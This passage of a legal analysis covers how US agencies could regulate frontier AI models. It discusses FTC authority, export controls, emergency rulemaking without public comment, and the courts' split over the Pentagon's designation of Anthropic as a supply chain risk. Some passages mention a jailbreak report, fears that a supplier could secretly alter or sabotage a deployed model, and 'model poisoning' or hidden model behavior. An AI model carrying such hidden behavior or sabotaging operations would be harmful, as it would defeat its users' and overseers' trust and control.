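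That precedent supports a rule requiring developers to test a model before advertising it as safe. A rule requiring tests even when the developer makes no safety claim would be harder to justify. The FTC would have to show that releasing an untested model is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits. It could show this more easily for fraud or stolen data than for a biological attack that has never happened and whose victims might not be the developer's customers. The FTC must also have reason to believe the practice is widespread before it proposes a rule.

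Because this version relies on a domestic consumer law, the government could not make a foreign-affairs argument, and the major questions doctrine would apply in full. A court might see a duty to run a few tests as ordinary regulation. But if the FTC could also decide which models were safe enough to release, a judge would probably ask why Congress had never mentioned such a power over a major industry.

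Rulemaking under Section 18 is also slow. The FTC began work on its "click-to-cancel" rule for subscriptions in 2019 and finished it in 2024. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives.

Export law (ECRA) is the weakest basis for the rule as written, but the hardest to defeat in court. BIS could make testing a condition of a license to send a model's weights abroad. It has much less authority over hosted models, since using one is probably not an export. It has no authority over a release limited to Americans in the United States, but a developer that cannot easily check its users' nationality might have to test anyway, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed.

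*Loper Bright* may not help a challenger here, because ECRA exempts BIS from the section of the APA on which the decision rests. The major questions doctrine would conflict with ultra vires review, the narrow kind that ECRA leaves, because the government loses under the doctrine when a statute is unclear but wins under ultra vires review. A challenger could point out that the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs without looking for a clear prohibition in IEEPA. BIS could reply that IEEPA has no exemption like ECRA's, and that six justices did not apply the doctrine even to the tariffs. BIS's argument seems stronger, but this conflict gives an exporter a better case than Changji Esquel had.

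Agencies could partly regulate frontier AI under existing statutes by dividing the work. The Commerce Department could collect test results under the Defense Production Act, the FTC could police safety claims, and BIS could put conditions on exports of model weights. None of these measures would clearly let the government delay the release of a hosted model until someone had tested it.

### The FTC investigates developers case by case

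An agency can also enforce an old statute against one company at a time without writing a rule. The FTC opened an investigation of AI developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that an official confirmed the investigation on September 30. METR evaluates frontier models and is not a developer.

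On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

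A statute authorizes the FTC's demands, unlike the SI Force's disclosure order of five days earlier. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and judges usually do.

Courts have let the FTC apply its old law to new technology. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency sue a hotel chain over weak data security after hackers had broken into the chain's computers three times, even though the agency had no rule on the subject. A lawsuit over AI safety would be easiest to win on deception, because an unfairness claim would require the same proof of consumer injury that a rule would.

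Agencies can start case-by-case enforcement quickly, but they are slow to finish it. The FTC began investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT in 2023, and the investigation was still open in September 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025). By then OpenAI had moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation unless the company broke an existing rule or order.

An FTC settlement could require one developer to test its models for years, but it would not bind other developers, and its terms would have to be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order to maintain "reasonable" data security because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to release only "safe" models would have the same flaw. To write a precise enough order, the FTC would have to choose specific tests, which is most of the technical work of writing a rule.

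### Do these rulings disable regulation?

Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright* for the three liberal justices, argued that Congress knows it cannot write complete statutes. New problems appear years after a law passes, and filling the gaps takes technical knowledge and choices between competing goals. She thought Congress would rather leave that work to an agency, which has experts and answers to an elected president. She listed "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" among the questions that judges would now largely decide.

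The majority replied that Congress can delegate as much as it likes, within constitutional limits, but has to do so in the statute. Judges then enforce that delegation instead of inferring one from a gap in the text. This approach also makes the law more stable. Under *Chevron*, each administration could give the same words a new meaning, so a developer that had built its testing program around one reading might have had to start again after an election.

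The record since 2024 does not support the most alarming forecasts, such as Kagan's warning of a "massive shock to the legal system." The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *John Chisholm Recounts Loper Bright After Two Years* (2026) relays an argument that no such shock has come and that agencies still win most challenges. Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026) reports that a Justice Department attorney made a similar assessment in January. But win rates leave out the rules that agencies never proposed. They are also weak evidence about AI rules, because many of the cases concern statutes that agencies have applied to the same industries for decades.

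For frontier models, Kagan is largely right about old statutes and the majority is largely right about new ones. Congress could not have spoken clearly about frontier models in 1914 or 1950, so requiring clear language rules out most binding controls on their release under those laws, however sensible. A new statute could avoid the problem with a few ordinary phrases, such as an instruction to require "appropriate" tests and a power to define which models need them. Congress would also have to say explicitly whether the agency may block a release, because courts would be least willing to infer that power.

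## The pandemic emergency rules and the exceptions to public comment

Even an agency with clear authority from Congress normally has to take public comments before it can issue a binding rule. That could be too slow if people are already using a model released last week to break into computer systems. Agencies had a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the second half of 2021, three of them issued far-reaching emergency measures without asking for comments first, and the Supreme Court ruled on each measure within ten weeks.

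### Evictions, workplaces and hospitals

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first halted evictions in September 2020, reasoning that evicted tenants would crowd into shelters or relatives' homes and spread the virus. Congress extended the order by a month, and the CDC then renewed it three times. In June 2021, four Supreme Court justices voted to block the moratorium in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring, agreed that the CDC had exceeded its authority but voted to leave the moratorium in place because the agency planned to end it within weeks.

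Five weeks later, as the Delta variant spread, the CDC imposed a new moratorium, *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions in Communities With Substantial or High Transmission* (2021). It applied only in counties with substantial or high transmission, but that included more than 80% of counties. Landlords who violated the order risked a year in jail.

On November 5, 2021, two more agencies issued emergency rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told employers with at least 100 workers to require that they either get vaccinated or wear masks and test weekly. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated, with medical and religious exemptions.

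| | CDC eviction order | OSHA vaccine-or-test standard | CMS vaccine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | August 3, 2021 | November 5, 2021 | November 5, 2021 |
| Legal basis | 1944 law on the spread of disease between states | Emergency power in the 1970 workplace safety law | Power to set health and safety conditions for Medicare and Medicaid facilities |
| People covered | Up to 17 million tenants | About 84 million workers | About 10 million workers |
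| Reason for skipping comment | An order, not a rule; good cause as a fallback | The statute's own emergency procedure | Good cause |
| Supreme Court | Blocked 6–3, August 26, 2021 | Blocked 6–3, January 13, 2022 | Allowed 5–4, January 13, 2022 |
| Time in force | 23 days, after nearly 11 months of earlier orders | About four weeks, with an interruption | About 17 months after the ruling |

The figure for tenants comes from Quimbee's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, a study guide. OSHA's standard was barely in effect. A federal appeals court suspended it after one day, and another lifted the suspension in December. According to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Re-Implements Stay* (2022), employers had to adopt a policy by January 10 and begin testing by February 9. The Supreme Court therefore stopped the standard three days after the first deadline and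 before any testing was required.

### Why the health-worker rule survived

The 1970 law lets OSHA issue an emergency standard if workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or new hazards and the standard is necessary to protect them. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*, the Supreme Court majority thought this power covered dangers that come from work, whereas people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. The majority would have accepted narrower rules for jobs with special risks. Under the major questions doctrine, it required clearer authorization from Congress before OSHA could impose a general health measure on 84 million people.

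The three dissenters answered that a new virus spreading through workplaces is a new hazard, and that nothing in the statute excludes hazards that also exist outside work. They had a good argument on the text alone, but OSHA lost because it had never used the power on such a scale or for a danger so loosely connected to the job.

The CDC had a weaker case for its eviction ban. Its 1944 statute allows measures to stop disease from crossing state lines and gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. An eviction can spread disease only indirectly, when the tenant moves elsewhere. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Alabama Ass’n of Realtors v. Department of Health* (2021), the Court held that it "strains credulity" to read that law as authorizing a nearly nationwide eviction ban.

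CMS's staff vaccination rule matched the statute it relied on. Congress had told the Health Secretary to set the conditions he finds necessary for the health and safety of patients in facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. CMS already had rules on infection control and staff qualifications, and vaccinating nurses protects their patients. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report Biden v. Missouri* quotes the majority as saying that the rule "fits neatly within the language of the statute."

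Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities on January 13, so the different outcomes depended on them. The CMS rule covered ten million people, but they were a defined group working in facilities that CMS already regulated, whereas OSHA's standard reached about a quarter of the population.

CMS also needed a valid reason for skipping comment, and the Court accepted its explanation that the Delta variant and the coming winter flu season made delay dangerous. The Court rejected the other two measures for lack of authority, so a good reason for skipping comment would not have saved them, and it never decided whether those agencies should have taken comments. The justices declined to hear a renewed challenge to the health-worker rule in October 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Health-Care Vaccine Mandate Survives Supreme Court Appeal* (2022),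 and CMS withdrew the rule in June 2023.

### The three grounds for good cause

CMS relied on the APA's good cause exception, which lets an agency skip prior comment on any of three grounds:

- Comment is impracticable when the agency could not do its job in time, for example if it must close a gap in airline security before an attack.
- It is unnecessary when the change is minor and nobody is likely to object.
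- It is contrary to the public interest when the announcement itself would cause the harm. If the government proposed a price freeze, sellers would raise prices before it took effect.

An agency that skips public comment for good cause must state its reasons in the rule, and it needs good cause again to skip the 30-day wait before the rule takes effect. Courts read the good cause exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down an emergency rule that let diesel engine makers keep selling engines that missed a pollution limit if they paid a penalty. Only Navistar needed the rule. The court found that waiting for comments would have hurt mainly that company, which is not the kind of emergency the exception covers.

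In a recent example, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration issued an interim final rule on September 29, 2025, that sharply restricted commercial licenses for foreign drivers living in the United States. The rule would push nearly 200,000 drivers out of commercial work, according to CCJ's *FMCSA's non-domiciled CDL rule in limbo after court grants emergency stay motion* (2025). The agency said states could not check these drivers' records abroad and that it had to act at once to protect the public.

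On November 13, 2025, the D.C. Circuit voted 2 to 1 in *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* to suspend the rule, relying on the agency's own data. The agency had admitted that it lacked good evidence linking a driver's home country to safety. Foreign drivers held about 5% of commercial licenses, but the agency had identified only five fatal crashes involving them in 2025, or 0.2% of the roughly 2,400 involving large trucks and buses. The agency also expected less experienced drivers to replace the ones it removed, so it had not shown that the roads would become safer.

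Judge Henderson pointed out in dissent that the agency had never called the five crashes a complete list. But there would have to have been about 120 for these drivers' share of crashes to match their share of licenses.

Henderson's better argument was that judges should defer to the agency's prediction that publishing a proposal would make drivers rush to get licenses before the rule took effect. After the agency announced stricter training requirements in 2021, the number of licenses issued rose steadily and nearly doubled in the month before the deadline. The D.C. Circuit has long treated such a rush as good cause for skipping public comment. The majority did not discuss the prediction in its short order. The order is preliminary, so the argument may still succeed in another case, but an agency probably also has to show that the rush would do real harm.

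The agency had also ignored a law requiring it to consult the states before setting licensing standards. It said consultation was impracticable, but the law has no exception for that. The Supreme Court had let CMS postpone consultation with the states until after issuing the vaccine rule. An agency in a hurry therefore has to check the wording of every procedural requirement in its statute, because the good cause exception covers only the APA's requirements.

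The agency took comments until November 28 and published a final rule on February 13, 2026, 137 days after the emergency version. According to a brief in the next lawsuit, *Amicus Brief Rivera Lujan v. FMCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit put the first case on hold while it considers a challenge to the final rule. If the agency had published a proposal in September instead of the emergency rule, it might have had the same final rule by February without first losing in court.

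### When the agency caused the rush

Judges are suspicious when an agency creates its own emergency by waiting. In *NRDC v. NHTSA* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an indefinite delay of higher fines for carmakers that miss fuel-economy standards. The government argued that it had no time for comment because the fines were about to take effect. The court held that an agency's own delay cannot give it good cause, because otherwise any agency could skip comment by waiting until the last moment.

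The health-worker rule tested how far this principle goes. President Biden announced the vaccine requirement in September 2021, and CMS took two months to write it. The majority did not think the delay undermined the agency's claim that the rule was urgent. Justice Alito, writing for all four dissenters, objected that vaccines had been widely available for ten months and that the Court had not explained when an agency may "regulate first and listen later."

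Two months seems a reasonable time to write a rule covering 10 million people, and the Delta variant had changed the danger during the summer. But CMS could have fit a 30-day comment period into those two months by publishing a draft in September. The 5–4 vote suggests that an agency that delays longer, or faces a less obvious emergency, should expect to lose.

### How often agencies skip comment

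Agencies skip comment more often than the strict case law might suggest. GAO estimated in a 2012 report that agencies published about 35% of major rules from 2003 through 2010 without a proposal, citing good cause for 77% of those rules. Agencies often asked for comments afterward. They did so for 77 of these rules in GAO's sample, but never responded to the comments on 26 of them.

These figures predate the pandemic. They are also weak evidence of whether the agencies had a valid reason, because many such rules never face a lawsuit. Some carry out a statute with a short deadline, and others pay benefits that recipients welcome.

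*The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'* (Claussen and Meyer, 2025) reports that courts set aside 192 of the 246 agency actions challenged during the first Trump administration, or 78%. Most of those actions failed because the agency had skipped a required procedure or given inadequate reasons. A rule that restricted frontier models would almost certainly be challenged, so the 78% is a better guide to its risk than the 35%.

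### Military and foreign affairs functions

The APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions also removes the 30-day wait, and the agency does not have to prove an emergency. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) reports that courts have generally accepted the military exception for defense installations and procurement but have read the foreign-affairs exception more and more narrowly.

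Courts use two tests for a foreign affairs function: whether the rule "clearly and directly" involves foreign affairs, and whether public comment would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences." Both come from the reports Congress wrote on the APA in the 1940s. Rules that carry out an international agreement usually qualify. So did a program after the September 11 attacks that made men from certain countries register with the government. A federal appeals court reasoned that a public debate over which countries' citizens were dangerous could expose intelligence, offend those countries' governments and slow the response to an attack.

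Judges have been much less receptive when the government merely points to a border or a negotiation. In 2022 the federal trade court considered tariffs that the first Trump administration had imposed on Chinese goods while negotiating with China. Donohue notes that the court refused to apply the exception because the government had not explained what harm comments would do. The tariffs survived after the government gave better reasons for them.

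A 2020 case about 3D-printed guns is closer to AI, since it concerned files that people can share online. The State and Commerce departments had changed the export rules for those files, and a federal judge in Seattle found no evidence that public comment would have had undesirable consequences abroad. An appeals court lifted the judge's injunction in 2021, but it did so because it held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either department's export rules under the APA.

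Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to widen the foreign affairs exception in a notice published on March 14, 2025. He declared that all efforts by any federal agency to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders "constitute a foreign affairs function" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DOS adopts expansive view that all efforts by any government agency*). Read literally, the notice would cover a rule on foreign access to a hosted AI model.

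The Center for Immigration Studies' *Rubio Declares Most Immigration Actions Exempt from Federal Notice-and-Comment Requirements* gives a practical argument for the change. An agency has to deal with public comments before it can act, and a controversial proposal can attract a great many, as one 2018 immigration proposal did when it received 266,000. But Congress knew that comments take time when it required them, and it wrote the exemption for foreign affairs, not for everything that crosses a border.

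Claussen and Meyer expect courts to reject the notice, especially after *Loper Bright*. Earlier decisions support that forecast, because courts had already rejected narrower versions of Rubio's argument and a State Department notice cannot change the statute those courts applied.

The notice would change little for BIS's export controls, which Congress has already exempted from the comment requirement. It could matter more to the BIS office that wrote the connected-vehicle rule. A former official said in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* that this office relies on the main emergency-powers statute, which has no such exemption. Even if a court accepted the notice, a challenger could still attack the agency's authority and reasoning, because the foreign-affairs exception removes the comment period but not judicial review.

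### An emergency rule for a newly released model

Suppose a developer releases a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. Within a week, an agency issues an interim final rule that bars developers from offering any such model to the American public until CAISI has tested it. The rule governs domestic releases, so BIS's exemption would not cover it, and the agency would need good cause. It would have to find that:

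- the model gives people a dangerous ability that they could not easily get from models already available;
- serious harm is likely before even a short comment period could end;
- the rule would reduce that harm;
- the agency acted promptly once it learned of the danger.

In the first week, the agency might have the developer's own safety tests, results from CAISI if the developer had shared the model before release, and a few reports from outside researchers. It would probably not have careful comparisons with other models or much evidence of actual attacks. When Lutnick restricted Fable 5, officials had a report of a jailbreak, but Anthropic later said every other model it tested could do the same thing.

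A finding like that would weaken the government's case, as the crash data did in the truck-driver case. If other models offer the same help, users can switch to them, and removing one model makes nobody safer. The agency also could not easily fix a thin record later. In the truck-driver case, the D.C. Circuit refused to consider a new justification that the government offered in court, so an agency that got better test results a month later would have to issue a new rule.

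The agency could also argue that proposing a rule would cause a rush to act before it took effect. This would be persuasive for a model with published weights, because people would download copies that nobody could get back. It is less persuasive for a hosted model, since the developer can cut off access at any time. Other developers might still hurry to release their own models, but the agency would need evidence for that prediction, such as the licensing figures that Henderson cited.

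If officials had tested the model for 30 days before its release, they would have much better evidence of the danger, but a challenger would ask why they had not used those 30 days to take comments. The officials' best answer would be that the tests revealed an ability nobody had expected, or that the danger appeared only when outsiders got past the safeguards. The skipped comment period would be harder to defend if officials had been warning about the same ability for a year.

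Lack of authority is still the most likely reason a court would strike down a frontier AI rule. The CDC and OSHA both lost on that point, although the emergency was real and hundreds of thousands of people had died. No existing statute clearly lets an agency delay a hosted model's release until someone has tested it, and a court that finds no authority does not need to consider good cause. If Congress granted the authority, the agency's evidence would become the weakest point. Poor evidence could undermine both the claim of good cause and the explanation for the rule, as the same figures did in the truck-driver case.

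An emergency rule can have much of its effect before it loses in court. The new eviction order lasted 23 days, and the trucking rule was in force for 42 days before a court first paused it. Either would be a long time to keep a frontier model off the market. But a court suspended OSHA's standard in one day, so an agency could not count on its rule staying in force for weeks.

A narrower rule would have better prospects. For example, CMS might set emergency safety conditions for AI models that hospitals use to treat Medicare patients. Such a rule would resemble the vaccine rule in its statutory basis and in applying to a defined group.

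The CDC also suggested a way to avoid relying on good cause each time. It argued that its eviction order was not a rule, because the order applied a general disease-control regulation that had already gone through public comment. The Supreme Court did not address this argument. If Congress gave an agency power over frontier models, the agency could take comments once on a regulation defining the dangerous abilities and the evidence needed to act, then apply it to a particular model by order within days.

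## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and four days later he signed the formal designation. The designation needed no public comment because it was an order against one company rather than a rule. But the Pentagon had no exemption like ECRA's, so Anthropic could get full APA review.

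Two courts reached opposite results. Hegseth had invoked two statutes in separate letters, and Anthropic had to challenge each one in a different court, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from 2018 |
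| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, a government-wide ban and a ban on dealings with military contractors | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain |
| Request for an early pause | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
| Ruling | August 27, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon |

### From contract dispute to designation

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance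 data. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

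The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, his statement barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll.

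The government's whole rationale came afterward, in a four-page memorandum that Undersecretary Emil Michael signed on Monday, March 2, the next business day. Michael had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic and later became a vice chair of the SI Force. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had become unacceptable during the negotiations, partly because the company had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

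### Free speech and due process

Anthropic sued on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's actions 17 days later, and in August she ruled on the whole case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed.

Anthropic's first claim was retaliation for speech. It had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the second point. It argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation are not protected, but Judge Lin held that the limits on military AI are a matter of public concern. She could rely on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael had cited its public statements as a reason to distrust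 it.

The government could have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This was its best argument, because Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without being punished, and the designation came only after the company rejected the Pentagon's terms. But the restrictions had been in place for two years, and during that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also weakened its argument by saying that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed that danger, yet on February 24 Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid the designation by accepting them.

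Courts allow the government more control over the speech of its employees and contractors than over other people's speech. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because a customer has no power to forbid other companies from dealing with a supplier. She added that the government would have lost even if the leeway had applied.

The second claim was that Anthropic should have had some kind of hearing before the penalty. The Fifth Amendment protects a company against an official label that damages its reputation if the label also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had to notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence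 and let it reply in writing before listing it, unless there was a specific need for urgency.

The government may act first in an emergency, for example by freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. The Pentagon showed no comparable emergency. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and it decides for itself when to install a new version. It also had no need for secrecy, since it later filed its entire record on the court's public docket. Anthropic received notice of the designation on March 4, but according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit case, it did not get the written determination until March 19, ten days after it sued.

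Earlier notice would probably have exposed a basic mistake, the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Anthropic could have corrected it in a short letter before Hegseth signed anything. Michael had warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party." Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before installation. The government eventually stopped defending the claim.

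### The statute, the procedures and the reasons

Section 3252 lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Michael had argued that Anthropic met this definition because its contract terms gave it a veto over military operations. Judge Lin read the definition as covering secret tampering, not a position a company takes openly in a negotiation.

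The government then argued that such a hostile supplier might turn to sabotage. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could secretly alter their products. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. Lin said that even the greatest deference could not make this a risk of sabotage.

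Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was easier to decide, because the government admitted that no statute authorized it. The government asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote in his post. She treated the post as a final agency action that a court could review, because it announced a settled decision by the head of the department that took effect immediately.

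Congress left the usual procedures for barring a contractor out of section 3252 and required internal checks instead. The government conceded that it had made errors in carrying them out:

- Hegseth had to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He wrote that sentence, but nothing in the record discusses any alternative.
- His notices to congressional committees had to explain which alternatives he had considered. He sent six identical notices that did not.
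- A Pentagon regulation requires a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead.

The government called these errors harmless. A court can excuse an error only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the decision. Lin could not conclude that here, because the errors involved checks meant to test whether the designation was necessary.

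Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious. The government's explanation kept changing. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were warning of "model poisoning." The timing also looked bad, because Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The Supreme Court has accepted that an official may prefer an outcome before the agency studies it, but the agency in that case spent six weeks on its decision.

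The day after the designation, Michael also emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. Lin considered this evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. Officials who really expected sabotage would hardly have been eager to sign a new contract, though a customer in an ordinary commercial dispute may distrust a supplier and still want its product on better terms.

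### The remedy, and where the government won

Lin decided to cancel the designation and Hegseth's directive and to permanently bar the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had left that company's label in place while the Pentagon fixed its procedure. Lin refused to do the same because Anthropic's case involved more than procedural mistakes. She also denied the government a seven-day pause, noting that it had complied with her earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm. The Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

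The government won on several smaller points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's ban violated the separation of powers, because the company had cited the relevant procurement laws only in passing and because a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Five agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, defeated one of the APA claims because the record showed only interim steps to comply with the ban. Four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, had done nothing and won on every claim.

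Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the other case, objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin allowed, but it does not justify a label that Congress created for saboteurs or a ban that reached companies' civilian business.

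### The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion

The second statute is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under it can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The court applies much the same tests as under the APA.

On April 8 three judges refused to pause the exclusion while they considered the case. They expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm and acknowledged that it had raised "novel and difficult questions" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). But they described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict (Bloomberg Government,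 *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). They did agree to hear the case quickly.

On September 25, the same judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Katsas writing for himself and Judge Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. That support came largely from an undersecretary's four-page memorandum, apparently the same one that had failed to persuade the court in San Francisco. The majority also rejected the free speech claim because it thought Anthropic had been excluded for refusing the contract terms, not for its speech, as the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed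 from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) puts it. Judge Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

### Why the courts deferred differently

The difference is partly due to the statutes. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but an agency can postpone both when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The majority accepted that Hegseth could use this exception.

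The two courts also reviewed actions of very different scope. Lin considered a government-wide ban, an attempt to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, and two angry posts by the officials responsible. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the Pentagon could keep one product out of its own systems. Judges have long given the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers, so the narrower action was much easier to defend.

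The judges disagreed most about what to do when nobody fully understands a model. Lin wanted a specific reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic, and the opacity of its models was not one because every developer's models are opaque. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Their ruling treated balancing the risks from new technology as the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

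The majority's approach gives the government the most freedom where technical knowledge is weakest. No developer can prove that its model contains no hidden behavior, so an official who distrusts a company can always point to a risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The majority's best answer is that a mistake in a weapons system can kill people, and that the Pentagon should not have to wait for proof of bad intent before it changes suppliers.

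The majority's argument about the definition is stronger than its argument about urgency. The words "any person" support a broad reading. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and it is hard to see why it could not have spent one week of that time hearing from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit had insisted on that step in *Hesai* only 38 days earlier.

### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with the one in California, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's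 Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel delayed the effect of its decision. The delay does little for Anthropic because the judges never paused the exclusion. In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit panel ruled.

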